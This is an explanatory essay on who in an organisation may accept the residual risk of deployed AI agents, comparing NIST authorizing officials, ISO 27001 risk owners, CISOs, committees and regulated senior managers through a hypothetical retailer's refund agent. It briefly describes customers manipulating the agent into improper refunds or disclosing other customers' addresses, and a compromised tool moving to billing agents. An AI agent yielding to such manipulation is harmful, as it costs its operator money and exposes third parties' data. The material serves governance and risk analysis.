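# Who holds authority to accept residual risk from deployed autonomous agents

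## What residual risk is and what it means to accept it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and accepting it means operating a system while knowing of harm it may still cause. This decision has long been part of engineering and information security. It now also arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions, with limited human review of each step. An agent may answer a shop's customers, repair a company's software or approve a supplier's invoice. Testing and safeguards remove only some of the ways it can fail, so the organisation that deploys it operates it with the remaining risk. It is unsettled who has the authority to make that choice, partly because people use "accepting the risk" to mean several different things.

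### Risk, controls and what remains

*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses the same two factors, likelihood and impact. *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a vocabulary from the international standards body ISO, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO wrote this definition for risks that organisations face, so it covers a customer's loss only if that loss affects the organisation's own objectives. NIST's definition is more useful for an agent that deals with the public because it directly includes harm to individuals and communities.

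A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a harmful event. For agents, IMDA singles out access controls, which limit the data and tools an agent can reach; guardrails, which check what goes into the agent and what it does; and requirements for human approval. Controls differ in reliability. A written instruction never to refund more than the purchase price is a control, but a customer may persuade the agent to ignore it, whereas a payment system that rejects larger refunds works whatever the agent decides. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for making deployment decisions about agents, therefore recommends enforcing important prohibitions in ways that don't depend on the agent's interpretation, wherever feasible.

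Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls; the definitions collected under NIST's *residual risk* glossary entry differ only in wording. As van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment*, the term refers to the potential for harm that remains after treatment, not the damage left by an accident. A system therefore carries residual risk on its first day, before anything has gone wrong.

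In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a retailer's customer-service agent can issue refunds and read customer records. The agent handles 3,000,000 conversations a year, and 1 in 1,000 contains an attempt to manipulate it, such as claiming a refund for goods that were never returned or posing as another customer to get that customer's address. The retailer's controls stop 99% of these 3,000 attempts.

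3,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 30

So 30 attempts a year succeed. This figure gives only the frequency of incidents, while risk in NIST's sense also includes how much harm each one does and to whom. The agent also poses other risks, since it will sometimes refund the wrong amount with no attacker involved, or misread a complaint. Overall residual risk means all of these judged together, and the total may be unacceptable even if each risk alone is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the safety frameworks of companies building the most advanced models mostly decide on risks one at a time, and often omit the total or leave it implicit.

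### The four responses

An organisation that has found a risk can avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. NIST's glossary entry for *risk response* includes this list, and other lists in the entry add sharing. The retailer could avoid the risk of fraudulent refunds by taking the refund tool away from the agent. It could reduce the risk by sending every refund above a certain amount to an employee. It could transfer the risk by buying insurance or by having the software supplier agree in a contract to cover the losses. Or it could leave the agent unchanged and accept the 30.

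These options can be combined. Reducing a risk nearly always leaves some of it, and transferring it moves the financial cost but does nothing about the harm. If the agent reads a customer's address out to a stranger, an insurer's payment to the retailer does not make the address private again. So unless the retailer avoids the risk altogether, it ends up accepting some of it. In NIST's view, trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because no organisation can eliminate every failure and the attempt uses up resources needed for worse risks.

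IMDA also concludes in its framework that some risk will always remain, and that organisations should determine whether it "is of a tolerable level and can be accepted". The passage does not specify who within the organisation should decide this. IMDA later lists sample responsibilities for leaders, product teams, security teams and users, but does not expressly include accepting residual risk.

### What acceptance is not

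The international definition of risk acceptance, reproduced in the *risk acceptance* entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, is an "informed decision to take a particular risk". The words "informed" and "particular" distinguish acceptance from related concepts.

A related concept is risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. A tolerance is a limit set in advance. The retailer's board might set a limit on successful frauds across all its sales channels before anyone has proposed an agent. If 30 falls under that limit, that is a good reason to accept the risk, but somebody still has to assess this agent and its controls and decide. The limit may also be badly set or missing, and NIST expressly declines to prescribe one.

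Accountability, the duty to answer for the result, is harder to distinguish from acceptance because whoever accepts a risk should also be accountable for it. ISO defines a "risk owner" as a person or entity with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. In practice, people often have one without the other. A manager who inherits a running agent from her predecessor will have to explain its failures, though she never had the chance to reject the risk. Authority to manage a risk, for example by adding a filter, also need not include authority to declare the remaining risk acceptable. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "Responsibility Anchor" for a person or institutional role with formal authority to accept or reject residual risk. A product owner or security owner qualifies only if the role actually carries that authority. An agent does not qualify,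 even when the logs record that it carried out the work. One reason, given in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable for what it did.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm, and knowing who is liable does not tell us who accepted the risk, or whether anyone did. A court may order a company to compensate a customer for harm from a risk that no one at the company had considered. A company may also knowingly accept a risk when any losses would fall entirely on other people.

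Ignorance is the hardest case for an outsider to distinguish from acceptance, because the agent runs either way. If nobody at the retailer has estimated how many manipulations succeed, nobody has accepted the 30 that do. It is difficult to say how common this is among real agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Developers may test without publishing the results, so these figures don't establish negligence. But for most of these products, buyers who rely on the public record cannot tell whether the developer tested, and can hardly make an informed decision about a risk that no one has described to them.

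Even a properly informed acceptance may be wrong. Van Lier and colleagues adopt a distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability, since an organisation, a market or a majority may accept a technology because the people it affects lack information or have no realistic alternative. They add that applying every available measure may still leave too much risk. They would also ask who bears the risk and who has the power to accept it.

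### What makes an acceptance real

If acceptance is an informed decision about a particular risk, that risk has to be stated. A person can agree to or reject "We expect about 30 successful manipulations a year, leading to improper refunds or disclosure of records," and later experience can prove it wrong. "The agent may make mistakes" is too vague for either.

Accepting residual risk also requires someone with acceptance authority, which is the recognised power to make the decision for an organisation, including the power to refuse and keep the agent switched off. Someone who can only sign, or only delay, is recording a decision that others have made. US federal agencies give this power over their information systems to a senior official called the authorizing official, who can "formally assume responsibility" for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk, according to NIST's *authorizing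 official* glossary entry.

The decision needs a record that describes the system actually running. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agents, describes how the two diverge. An executive accepts a risk from a summary. An operator later meets the same risk as a puzzling state of the system, and an auditor may then have to reconstruct whether the organisation deployed what the executive accepted. Cuneo and colleagues would have the record name the person who decided, the versions in use and the conditions attached. They also separate acceptance from two other things a deployment needs: evidence that the technology works, and permission under law, contract and company policy. None of these establishes the others. For example, the retailer's agent may pass its tests and have legal approval before anyone has accepted the 30.

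Finally, an acceptance should expire. Under a note to the international definition, accepted risks are subject to monitoring and review, and van Lier and colleagues consider a risk acceptable only if that judgement can be changed. An end date is the firmest way to secure this, because the permission lapses without a fresh decision, whereas a missed review leaves it in force. For the retailer, a usable acceptance might state the expected 30 incidents, identify the model, the tools and the refund limit, name somebody who could have refused, and expire after six months or on any change to the model or the tools, whichever comes first.

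### The parties to a deployed agent

The retailer is one of several parties that contribute to a deployed agent or are affected by it. IMDA's account of the supply chain runs from model developers, through the providers of platforms, tools and finished systems, to the deployer and end users. The list here is shorter, but adds people outside the chain at the end.

| Party | Role | In the retailer's case |
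|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying AI model | An AI company |
| System provider | Builds the agent around the model and supplies it | A customer-service software firm |
| Deployer | Runs the agent | The retailer |
| End user | Gives the agent tasks or deals with it directly, usually on terms someone else wrote | A customer in the chat |
| Affected third party | Can suffer harm from the agent without running or using it | A customer who never opened the chat, but whose record the agent shows to an impostor |

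One organisation can fill several of these roles. A retailer that built its own agent would be both system provider and deployer. (In the EU AI Act, "provider" and "deployer" are legal categories with duties attached.) The division of roles matters for acceptance because it also divides knowledge. Staufer and colleagues observe that an agent assembled on a business platform is the joint product of the platform and its customer, and that neither fully controls or sees what the other has contributed. The platform cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model. The retailer's 99% depends on the model's training, the provider's filters and the retailer's own refund settings, so no single party can vouch for the whole figure from its own knowledge.

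### Why agents strain sign-off

Much of this applies to any software bought from a supplier. Agents make it harder, first because they act. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer she is owed money, an employee can still catch the mistake before anything is paid, but an agent with a refund tool will already have sent the money.

Their tasks are also open-ended. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents as working towards underspecified objectives without continuous human intervention, and warns that their unpredictability makes security risks difficult to assess fully before deployment. Conventional approval starts from a list of what the system will do. With a general-purpose agent, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*,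 the assessor has to approve activities that no one can enumerate. As a result, many such agents never leave the experimental stage. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions until it fits an ordinary risk assessment, which rules out some of the uses that made it attractive.

Agents also change after approval. Suppose the model developer releases a new version, and the retailer's controls now stop 98% of manipulation attempts instead of 99%. Successful manipulations double from 30 a year to 60, but the signed acceptance was for 30. An agent's tools can change too. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without thoroughly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, exploits permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle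 billing and refunds.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays out money and reads customer records does not clearly fit that description, so a cautious retailer might choose to avoid the risk. The agencies also advise organisations to define risk ownership in their policies, which assumes there is someone suitable to name. The retailer's head of customer service wants the agent because of the three million conversations. The head of security knows how the controls failed in testing, though the system provider knows the filters better. The board can overrule both managers, and nobody has consulted the customers. Which of them, if any, may decide that 30 is acceptable?

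## The senior official who signs in information security

In a US federal agency, one senior official, rather than the manager who runs the agent or the people who tested it, would decide whether the 30 successful manipulations are acceptable. Federal policy requires agencies to make such decisions under the Risk Management Framework. The current guide is NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2. The framework is voluntary for private organisations such as the retailer, but the guide explains in detail what it takes for one named executive to accept a system's risk.

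The authorizing official must decide whether the security and privacy risk to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation is acceptable. At least formally, this includes risk to people outside the agency, such as a stranger whose address leaks.

### The authorize step

The step begins with the authorization package. The system owner, the official responsible for buying, running and maintaining the system, normally assembles it. It has three main parts. The security and privacy plans describe the system's requirements and the controls that are in place or planned. The assessment reports give an assessor's findings on whether those controls work. The plan of action and milestones lists the weaknesses the owner intends to fix, with resources and dates. An owner who disagrees with a finding can attach a rebuttal but cannot alter the finding. If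 the system handles personal data, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package before anyone accepts the risk.

The next step is the risk determination, in which the authorizing official, or a representative, reviews the package with the senior security and privacy officials. Whoever oversees risk across the whole agency may add information the package lacks, such as the agency's risk tolerance or which other systems depend on this one. For the retailer, the 99% would appear in an assessment report, and at this step somebody would convert it into 30 incidents a year and ask how bad each would be.

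The official then chooses a response. If the official decides to reduce a risk, the work goes into the plan of action and an assessor retests the repaired control. If the official accepts the risk, the weakness stays in the assessment report and staff monitor it for changes, but it needs no entry in the plan of action. Acceptance can therefore take a known weakness off the repair list, which is a good reason to restrict who can accept risks.

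In the fourth task, the official consults the agency-wide risk function once more and approves or refuses. An approval carries terms and conditions, such as a limit on the number of users, and usually an end date. A refusal keeps a new system out of operation and halts all activity on one already running. Finally, if the head of the agency has delegated these decisions, the authorizing official reports them, along with any significant weaknesses, to other senior officials, who can then consider each decision in the context of the agency's total risk.

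### Who may not sign

An agency head can delegate the power to accept risk to officials further down, but those officials cannot delegate it again. NIST says the authorization step is meant to provide organisational accountability, and it expects authorizing officials to be senior enough to understand and accept the risks. They typically control the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. If they could delegate acceptance to a deputy, the decision might fall to someone without the budget to fix the system or the authority to stop it. Contractors cannot hold the role for federal agencies, so a supplier cannot accept the risk of its own product on an agency's behalf.

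Only the official can make the decision and sign it. A designated representative, appointed by the official, may do nearly everything else, including approving the assessment plan, analysing the package, and working with the system owner on repairs after a refusal.

The system owner cannot sign because separating that role from the authorizing official's avoids a conflict of interest, as NIST (2021) explains in an FAQ. Owners may judge a finding inconsequential and leave it unrepaired, but it stays in the report, which the authorizing official is responsible for reviewing and understanding. The assessor rates how serious the weaknesses are and can recommend repairs, but does not decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The system security officer advises the owner and often handles daily security. The framework lists even the agency's head of information security as a possible representative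 or assessor, whereas the chief information officer may be the authorizing official for selected systems.

Agencies do not always separate the roles of system owner and authorizing official. TIGTA (2024), the inspector general for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), recommended that the IRS require a unique owner and authorizing official for every cloud system. The IRS agreed to align its separation of duties with the guidance.

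The separation is also narrower than it looks. NIST suggests that an organisation can match the authorizing official to the business owner, and the system owner to the programme manager. The signer may then be the system owner's boss and want the system just as much. An agency that worries about this can have two or more officials accept the risk in a joint authorization, which remains valid only while they agree.

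### Using a system that someone else has authorised

An authorizing official can issue four kinds of decision. An authorization to operate lets the agency run a system. A common control authorization covers safeguards that several systems share, such as a building's physical security. A denial refuses permission. An authorization to use is for a customer organization that wants to use a system another body has already authorized, and is the closest match to buying an agent.

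The customer's own authorizing official reviews the provider's package instead of repeating the whole assessment. The official considers how old the results are, whether the provider tested the system in a similar environment, and how sensitive the customer's information is. If the package has too little evidence or the controls are too weak, the customer can ask for more of either, and can add its own controls if the provider declines. The official then signs a statement accepting the risk of using the system.

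The provider accepts the risk of the system it offers when it authorizes that system, and the customer separately accepts the risk of using it with the customer's own information. The customer's authorization does not get its authority from the provider's, and NIST gives the official who signs it the same responsibility as one who issues a full authorization to operate. So the retailer could rely on its software supplier's tests of the filters, but not on the supplier's opinion that 30 incidents a year are tolerable.

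The match is imperfect because an authorization to use requires a valid authorization to operate from a federal body, and a commercial supplier will often have nothing equivalent. A sales document or test certificate can serve as evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone has accepted the risk. The retailer would have to apply the method without a prior authorization and examine more for itself.

The second difficulty is that the statement concerns security and privacy risk to the information that the system processes, stores or transmits. That covers a fraudster who talks the agent into revealing an address, but it may not cover an agent that misreads an honest complaint and refunds the wrong amount, with no attacker and no leak. An organisation that adopted NIST's wording unchanged could therefore have a valid signature without anyone having accepted the risk of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

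### Expiry and ongoing authorization

An authorization to operate normally has a termination date, which the official can move to an earlier date if concern grows. According to NIST, there is no interim authorization for systems that aren't ready, though an official may approve a short period of live testing before all the controls are complete. An authorization to use needs no end date. It lasts as long as the customer accepts the risk and the provider's own authorization remains in order. The customer is responsible for making sure the provider reports significant changes.

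Agencies can also replace the end date with ongoing authorization, but only if the system has passed a complete initial review and the agency's monitoring programme is good enough to keep the official informed. The official then reviews the risk at a set frequency, and immediately when certain events occur. NIST's examples include a new threat, an upgraded application, a change in the supply chain and a change of authorizing official.

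That last trigger applies when a new manager inherits a running system. She reviews the file because her predecessor's acceptance does not automatically transfer to her. If she finds the risk acceptable, she signs a new or updated decision and takes over responsibility. If not, she can start a new review or impose new conditions.

Ongoing authorization suits agents in one respect, because an event trigger would send the decision back to the official at once when the new model raises the retailer's successful manipulations from 30 to 60. But somebody has to notice the change, and NIST warns that changes made by external providers can be difficult to detect. A new version of the model behind a supplier's service is one such change. If the trigger fails and the authorization has no end date, the agent keeps running under an acceptance of 30 successful manipulations. A retailer that cannot yet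 measure its agent's failures automatically would do better to keep the end date.

### Risk owners under ISO/IEC 27001

Many private companies instead follow ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Under this standard, the organisation sets criteria for accepting risk, identifies its risks and names an owner for each. It then plans how to treat the risks, and must get the owners to approve the plan and accept the residual risks.

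Acceptance therefore applies to each risk, whereas under NIST it applies to a whole system. At the retailer, the finance director might own refund fraud and the head of data protection might own the disclosure of customer records. Each would probably understand their own risk better than a single executive would understand both. The arrangement is also more flexible. The standard does not set a rank for risk owners or specifically forbid the person who runs a system from accepting its risks, although one of its reference controls calls for separating conflicting duties.

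The drawback is that each owner may accept a reasonable share of the risk while nobody judges the whole. The standard permits a company to prevent this by naming one owner for the agent's overall residual risk, while NIST's method requires that single decision.

### The case for a single senior signer

The best argument for the authorizing official is that accepting risk means comparing the dangers of using a system with the consequences of refusing it, and few people can see both. Assessors know how the controls failed, but not necessarily what happens if the agency goes without the system or keeps an older and perhaps less secure one for another year. A security team that is blamed for breaches but never for delays has reason to refuse too often. The executive responsible for the work also sees the harm that refusing can do.

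Control of a budget also matters, because an official who has it can pay to repair a weakness instead of only accepting it or complaining about it. That official cannot plausibly claim that there was no alternative to accepting the risk.

An official who signs alone can't assume, as a committee member might, that someone else checked the hard part. Investigators also know whom to ask about the decision. A single signature doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it makes a careless one easier to trace, which may encourage care beforehand.

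### What auditors have found

The usual complaint about this method is the paperwork. Nextgov reported in *FDIC’s Temporary Wi-Fi Network Tool Doesn’t Have Needed Security Authorizations* (2021) that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, could not use a wireless tool on which it had spent more than $1.2 million. The tool's security authorization had been pending for over a year and a half, and officials expected one part of it to take until July 2022. The model inside an AI agent would go through several versions during a delay that long.

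Paperwork can also take up effort without informing anyone. In an audit dated 1 April 2026 (summarised by the Washington research institute FDD, 2026), inspectors examined 45 high-impact systems at the Federal Aviation Administration, meaning those whose compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, 38 lacked up-to-date documentation for required controls. The agency had also been recording vulnerabilities in an internal tool instead of relying on the department's official system. An official who consulted only the official record could have accepted a risk without seeing all of it.

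NIST's answer is to automate updates to the package and reuse earlier test results, which should reduce the labour. These measures cannot help if staff enter weaknesses in the wrong place. The Department of the Interior's inspector general found wider problems there, concluding in *The U.S. Department of the Interior's Cyber Risk Management Practices* (2023) that the department's practices left its systems at increased risk of compromise.

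Senior officials may also have too many authorization packages to read. The Defense Department's inspector general found that authorizing officials had not reviewed all the required documents when they re-evaluated their authorizations for five commercial cloud services, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Inspector General*. The finding does not show whether they lacked time, trusted a familiar supplier, or had some other reason.

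Rushed assessments do similar damage lower down. After a massive data breach, the Office of Personnel Management ran an authorization "sprint". Its auditors concluded that the assessors had lacked enough accurate and complete information for valid decisions, according to GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017). The office's chief information officer replied that the auditors had not seen all the documents, as FCW reported in *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017). The auditors conceded that a system without a valid authorization is not necessarily insecure, but said it is much more likely to contain undiscovered weaknesses.

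The most serious objection is pressure to approve, because an official under pressure may read everything and sign anyway. In June 2025 an internal assessment at the Social Security Administration considered a plan to copy Numident, the agency's master file of Social Security number holders. The assessors described unauthorised access to it as potentially catastrophic and recommended against using the real data. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), the data appears to have moved in late June, and in July the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, signed a provisional authorization. He judged that the business need outweighed the security risk and added, "I accept all risks associated with this implementation and operation." He and the official who approved the transfer both had links to DOGE, the Trump administration's government-efficiency team.

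The agency disputes that the data was in danger. Social Security commissioner Bisignano (2025) wrote to the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the acting head of information security had investigated the allegation of an unsecured cloud environment and found it baseless, since the server was secured and continuously monitored. This reply addresses the size of the risk but not the form of the acceptance, in which "all risks" is too vague to show which of the assessors' concerns the signer had weighed. The agency's inspector general, SSA OIG, has separately recommended that it follow a standardised process to accept and monitor risks.

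Still, the framework allows an authorizing official to overrule the assessors, and the role would have little purpose otherwise. Requiring a named signer exposes bad risk acceptances more reliably than it prevents them. In this episode, outsiders could judge the decision only because the record included a written warning, a stated reason and the signer's name.

The pressure can come from a job description as well as from a superior. A White House fact sheet (2025) recast agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", with a duty to promote adoption of lower-risk AI and mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI. Having someone else review the system before the official signs can help counter this pressure. The text of a federal AI memorandum that ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organisation, published includes a process for independent review of high-impact uses "before risk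 acceptance". Such a review gives the official more information but does not change who signs.

Inspectors general look for faults, so these cases cannot show how often authorization fails or how it compares with other methods. The most instructive case for the buyer of an agent may be the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's call-centre system. The bureau began using it without a proper assessment or an authorization to operate, so nobody with the proper authority had accepted its risk. MeriTalk reported that the inspector general blamed operational priorities and "an overreliance on vendor-provided security information".

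### NIST's work on agents

NIST has published a good deal on agents since 2025. Its project to adapt its security controls to AI is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". An overlay is a ready-made set of controls, tailored from a standard baseline to a particular kind of system. NIST proposed five in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. By October 2026 it had released a discussion outline for only one, which covers predictive AI.

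Other publications deal with parts of the problem. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on agents' identity, authentication and authorization. In that field, authorization means permission for an agent to reach some data or tool, not acceptance of the risk of running it. On 9 November, NIST (2026) issued a draft classification of attacks on agents and the countermeasures against those attacks, with comments open until 18 December. The draft could give an assessor a better list of things to test.

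In October, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. They include verifying and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume after an incident, but not accepting the residual risk of a deployment.

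So far this work has added to the evidence in the package but has not changed who signs it. The overlays draw on NIST's existing catalogue of controls. One of these controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires a senior official to authorise a system before it begins operating, and it is included in the low, moderate and high baselines. The summary of the authorize step on NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) page, updated in September 2025, also still calls for a senior official. Whether such an official can accept risks that assessors cannot characterise is a separate problem.

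### Who would sign for the retailer's agent

If the retailer's chief operating officer oversees customer service, controls the agent's budget and can switch the agent off, she is the natural authorizing official.

| Person or body | Nearest role in NIST's framework | Power over the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief operating officer | Authorizing official | Accepts, sets conditions or refuses |
| Head of customer service | System owner | Assembles the package |
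| Head of security | Designated representative or assessor | Analyses the risk or tests the controls |
| Head of data protection | Senior privacy official | Reviews the package before the decision |
| Board | Head of agency | Sets the tolerance and assigns the authority |
| Software supplier | External provider | Supplies evidence and reports changes |

The senior official would issue something close to an authorization to use, relying on the supplier's evidence for the filters and on the retailer's own tests for the refund settings. To cover the whole agent, her statement would have to go beyond NIST's wording to include mistaken refunds that involve no attacker. The six-month limit and the review on any change of model would bring the rise to 60 back to her.

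The retailer could also follow the framework fully and get a weaker result. The head of customer service could make one of her product managers the system owner and become the authorizing official herself. Different people would then hold the two roles, as NIST requires, but one would report to the other and both would want the launch. Companies often argue over whether the business side or the security side should prevail in such decisions, and NIST's rules do not settle the question. The rules also do not require the agreement of the customers whose addresses the agent may reveal, although the signer is supposed to consider the harm to them.

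## Who signs for agents inside companies

A private company outside the federal rules decides for itself who accepts an agent's residual risk. The main candidates are the manager who owns the business process, the chief information security officer (CISO), a committee and, in some regulated industries, a senior manager whom a regulator can punish personally. Useful points of comparison are whether the signer knows the risk, can refuse to accept it, can pay for a fix, and loses anything if the agent does harm.

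### The owner of the business process

At the retailer this is the head of customer service. The best argument for her is that she knows what the agent replaces. If fraudsters used to fool her human staff 80 times a year, 30 successful manipulations of the agent would be an improvement, and she may be the only manager who has the earlier figure. She also knows what a wrong refund costs, and she can hire people to check large refunds.

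Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on cyber risk, recommends that every significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk-oversight owner, with one owner accountable for the outcome. It also recommends that the company write down who can approve a deployment and who can pause it.

The department manager's weakness as a signer is that she depends on others to tell her whether the controls work and has probably promised her superiors the savings. She can refuse to sign only by giving up her own project. Fraudulent refunds come out of her budget, so she has reason to care about them, but a leaked address may cost her department nothing.

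### The chief information security officer

A CISO knows how attackers behave and has often seen similar controls fail elsewhere in the company. She can notice when three departments' agents all depend on one supplier's filter, which none of the business owners would see. She can usually cut off an agent's access quickly, and she gains little from its launch.

Even so, Deloitte describes the CISO as a coordinator who defines controls and escalation rules without becoming the "default owner of the business outcome", because AI risk involves operations, data, compliance, suppliers and finance as well as security. The CISO has no special knowledge of what the agent's ordinary mistakes cost. She may have the budget for a better filter but not for ten more people to read refund requests.

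Many large companies also have no chief information security officer (CISO). Between December 2025 and February 2026, Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with annual revenues of at least $1 billion. Only 49% reported having a CISO role, up from 31% in 2023.

### A committee

No single manager knows everything relevant, so a company can bring together people who each know a part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes a governance council with members from data, security, privacy, AI governance, technology, legal and business, plus one outsider. Such a council is well placed to judge the overall residual risk, and it remains in place when any one manager leaves.

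The council works only if it can make decisions rather than just recommendations, so the proposed charter lets it approve, set conditions on or refuse any deployment, and halt any system. Under the charter, a refusal rate of zero is also a reason for escalation, which is a sensible precaution against rubber-stamping.

Committees are slow, and their members share the blame so widely that nobody loses much. The delay can be tolerable. If successful manipulations of the retailer's agent rise from 30 to 60 a year just after a monthly meeting, waiting for the next one allows two or three extra incidents. A month would be far too long for an agent that moves millions of euros a day, but the charter allows extraordinary sessions. Shared blame is harder to fix, because adding members to improve the committee's knowledge also reduces each member's responsibility.

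### A senior manager who answers to a regulator

UK financial regulation deals most directly with who bears the consequences of a failure. The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager in advance, and the firm must file a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Financial Conduct Authority to act against the senior manager responsible for the activity. The authority must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Its rules also forbid a firm to pay an employee's fine or insure against it.

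Managers can accept risk under the regime, but they can be punished for carelessness, including carelessness about suppliers. A manager who investigates properly, accepts a stated risk and then sees it happen has not necessarily failed in this duty. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing adequately, including getting enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. A manager who relies on the vendor's test results when accepting an agent runs a similar risk.

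The threat of a personal penalty gives the manager a reason to ask hard questions and a good excuse to refuse. It may also lead the manager to keep long paper trails or reject useful systems, because the manager bears the penalty while the firm and its customers get most of the benefit. A senior manager responsible for hundreds of systems still relies on subordinates' reports. The retailer sells goods, so the regime does not cover its refunds, but it could imitate part of the regime by writing responsibility for the agent into an executive's contract and bonus terms.

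| Signer | Knows the risk | Can refuse | Can pay for a fix | Suffers if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Knows the process, relies on others for the controls | Yes, at the cost of her own project | Usually | When losses reach her budget |
| CISO | Knows attacks better than ordinary mistakes | Only if company policy grants a veto | Security tools, rarely extra staff | Mainly for breaches |
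| Committee | Widest knowledge, if members read the file | If its charter lets it decide | Through its senior members | Little, individually |
| Regulated senior manager | Relies on reports from below | Yes | Usually | Personally, if careless |

In most companies, the business side has the better claim to sign, provided the signer is senior enough to cancel the project and keep their position. At the retailer, that again points to the chief operating officer rather than the head of customer service.

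### How published schemes divide the decision

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) also makes the business side accountable for accepting risk. Its responsibility matrix separates doing a task from being accountable for it. Once a year, a policy auditor reassesses the risks and does the work of accepting them, and the business owner approves the result and is accountable for it. The CISO, the data protection officer and internal audit advise. The model is conceptual, and Goujon, an architect at IBM France, reports no trial of it.

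The rest of the matrix weakens the business owner's position. She is accountable only for accepting residual risk. She is consulted on new policies, but two other people sign them before they go into production. She is also only consulted on the emergency stop, which others can trigger. If the agent's behaviour changes in March and the next acceptance is due in December, she has no formal decision under the matrix in between. Because she must answer for the risk, she should at least be able to reopen her acceptance when the risk changes.

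In Darapaneni and colleagues' risk-assessment template, an AI governance officer, who reports to the chief executive, signs together with the engineering owner. The council also signs if any item is in Tier 3, the highest tier. Tier 3 items include giving an agent more autonomy than the council has set for its type of task, overriding a test that should have blocked a release, and allowing an irreversible action without review. The form also records what will trigger the next review.

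This brings changes back to the signers sooner than an annual acceptance would. But most triggers are departures from rules rather than amounts of harm. If the council's limits already allow the retailer's agent to work as it does, the officer and the engineer could together accept the 30 incidents. The head of customer service would sign nothing, although a business representative sits on the council. The same agent could therefore have entirely different signers under the two schemes.

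### One final signature or several

The number of people who sign off on a launch may differ from the number who can stop it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* uses the term "Responsibility Anchor" for whoever holds the formal authority to accept or reject residual risk, and it distinguishes two kinds of organisation. In a single-centre organisation, one anchor can overrule everyone else without changing the company's rules. A multi-anchor organisation has at least two anchors, each with a domain in which the others cannot overrule it.

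An organisation where five managers approve a release is still single-centre if the chief executive can override them all, while two engineers can be enough to form a multi-anchor one. The number of agents doesn't matter either. A founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty has more work to accept but is still the only person who can accept it. Darapaneni and colleagues' scheme looks single-centre on this test, despite its three signatures, because the charter lets the council decide on any deployment.

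Suppose the retailer's two risk owners under ISO/IEC 27001, the finance director for refund fraud and the head of data protection for customer records, each have the final say. The agent then needs both:

Accept(agent) = Accept(refund fraud) AND Accept(customer records)

If only the finance director accepts the risk, the agent cannot be deployed yet, however good its test results are. Joint acceptance prevents a manager who cares about money from trading away customers' privacy, but each added veto makes approval less likely. If every signer would independently accept 80% of proposals, two signers would pass 64% of them and four only 41%. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* limits this effect by requiring acceptance only from the anchors whose domains a change affects, so the head of data protection would not need to approve a new colour for the chat window.

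Authority to accept an agent's residual risk is separate from access to its software. An administrator may be able to deploy a new version of the agent without having the right to accept the risk it poses to customers, while a compliance officer with no access may have the right to reject that version.

### Approval tiers by type of action

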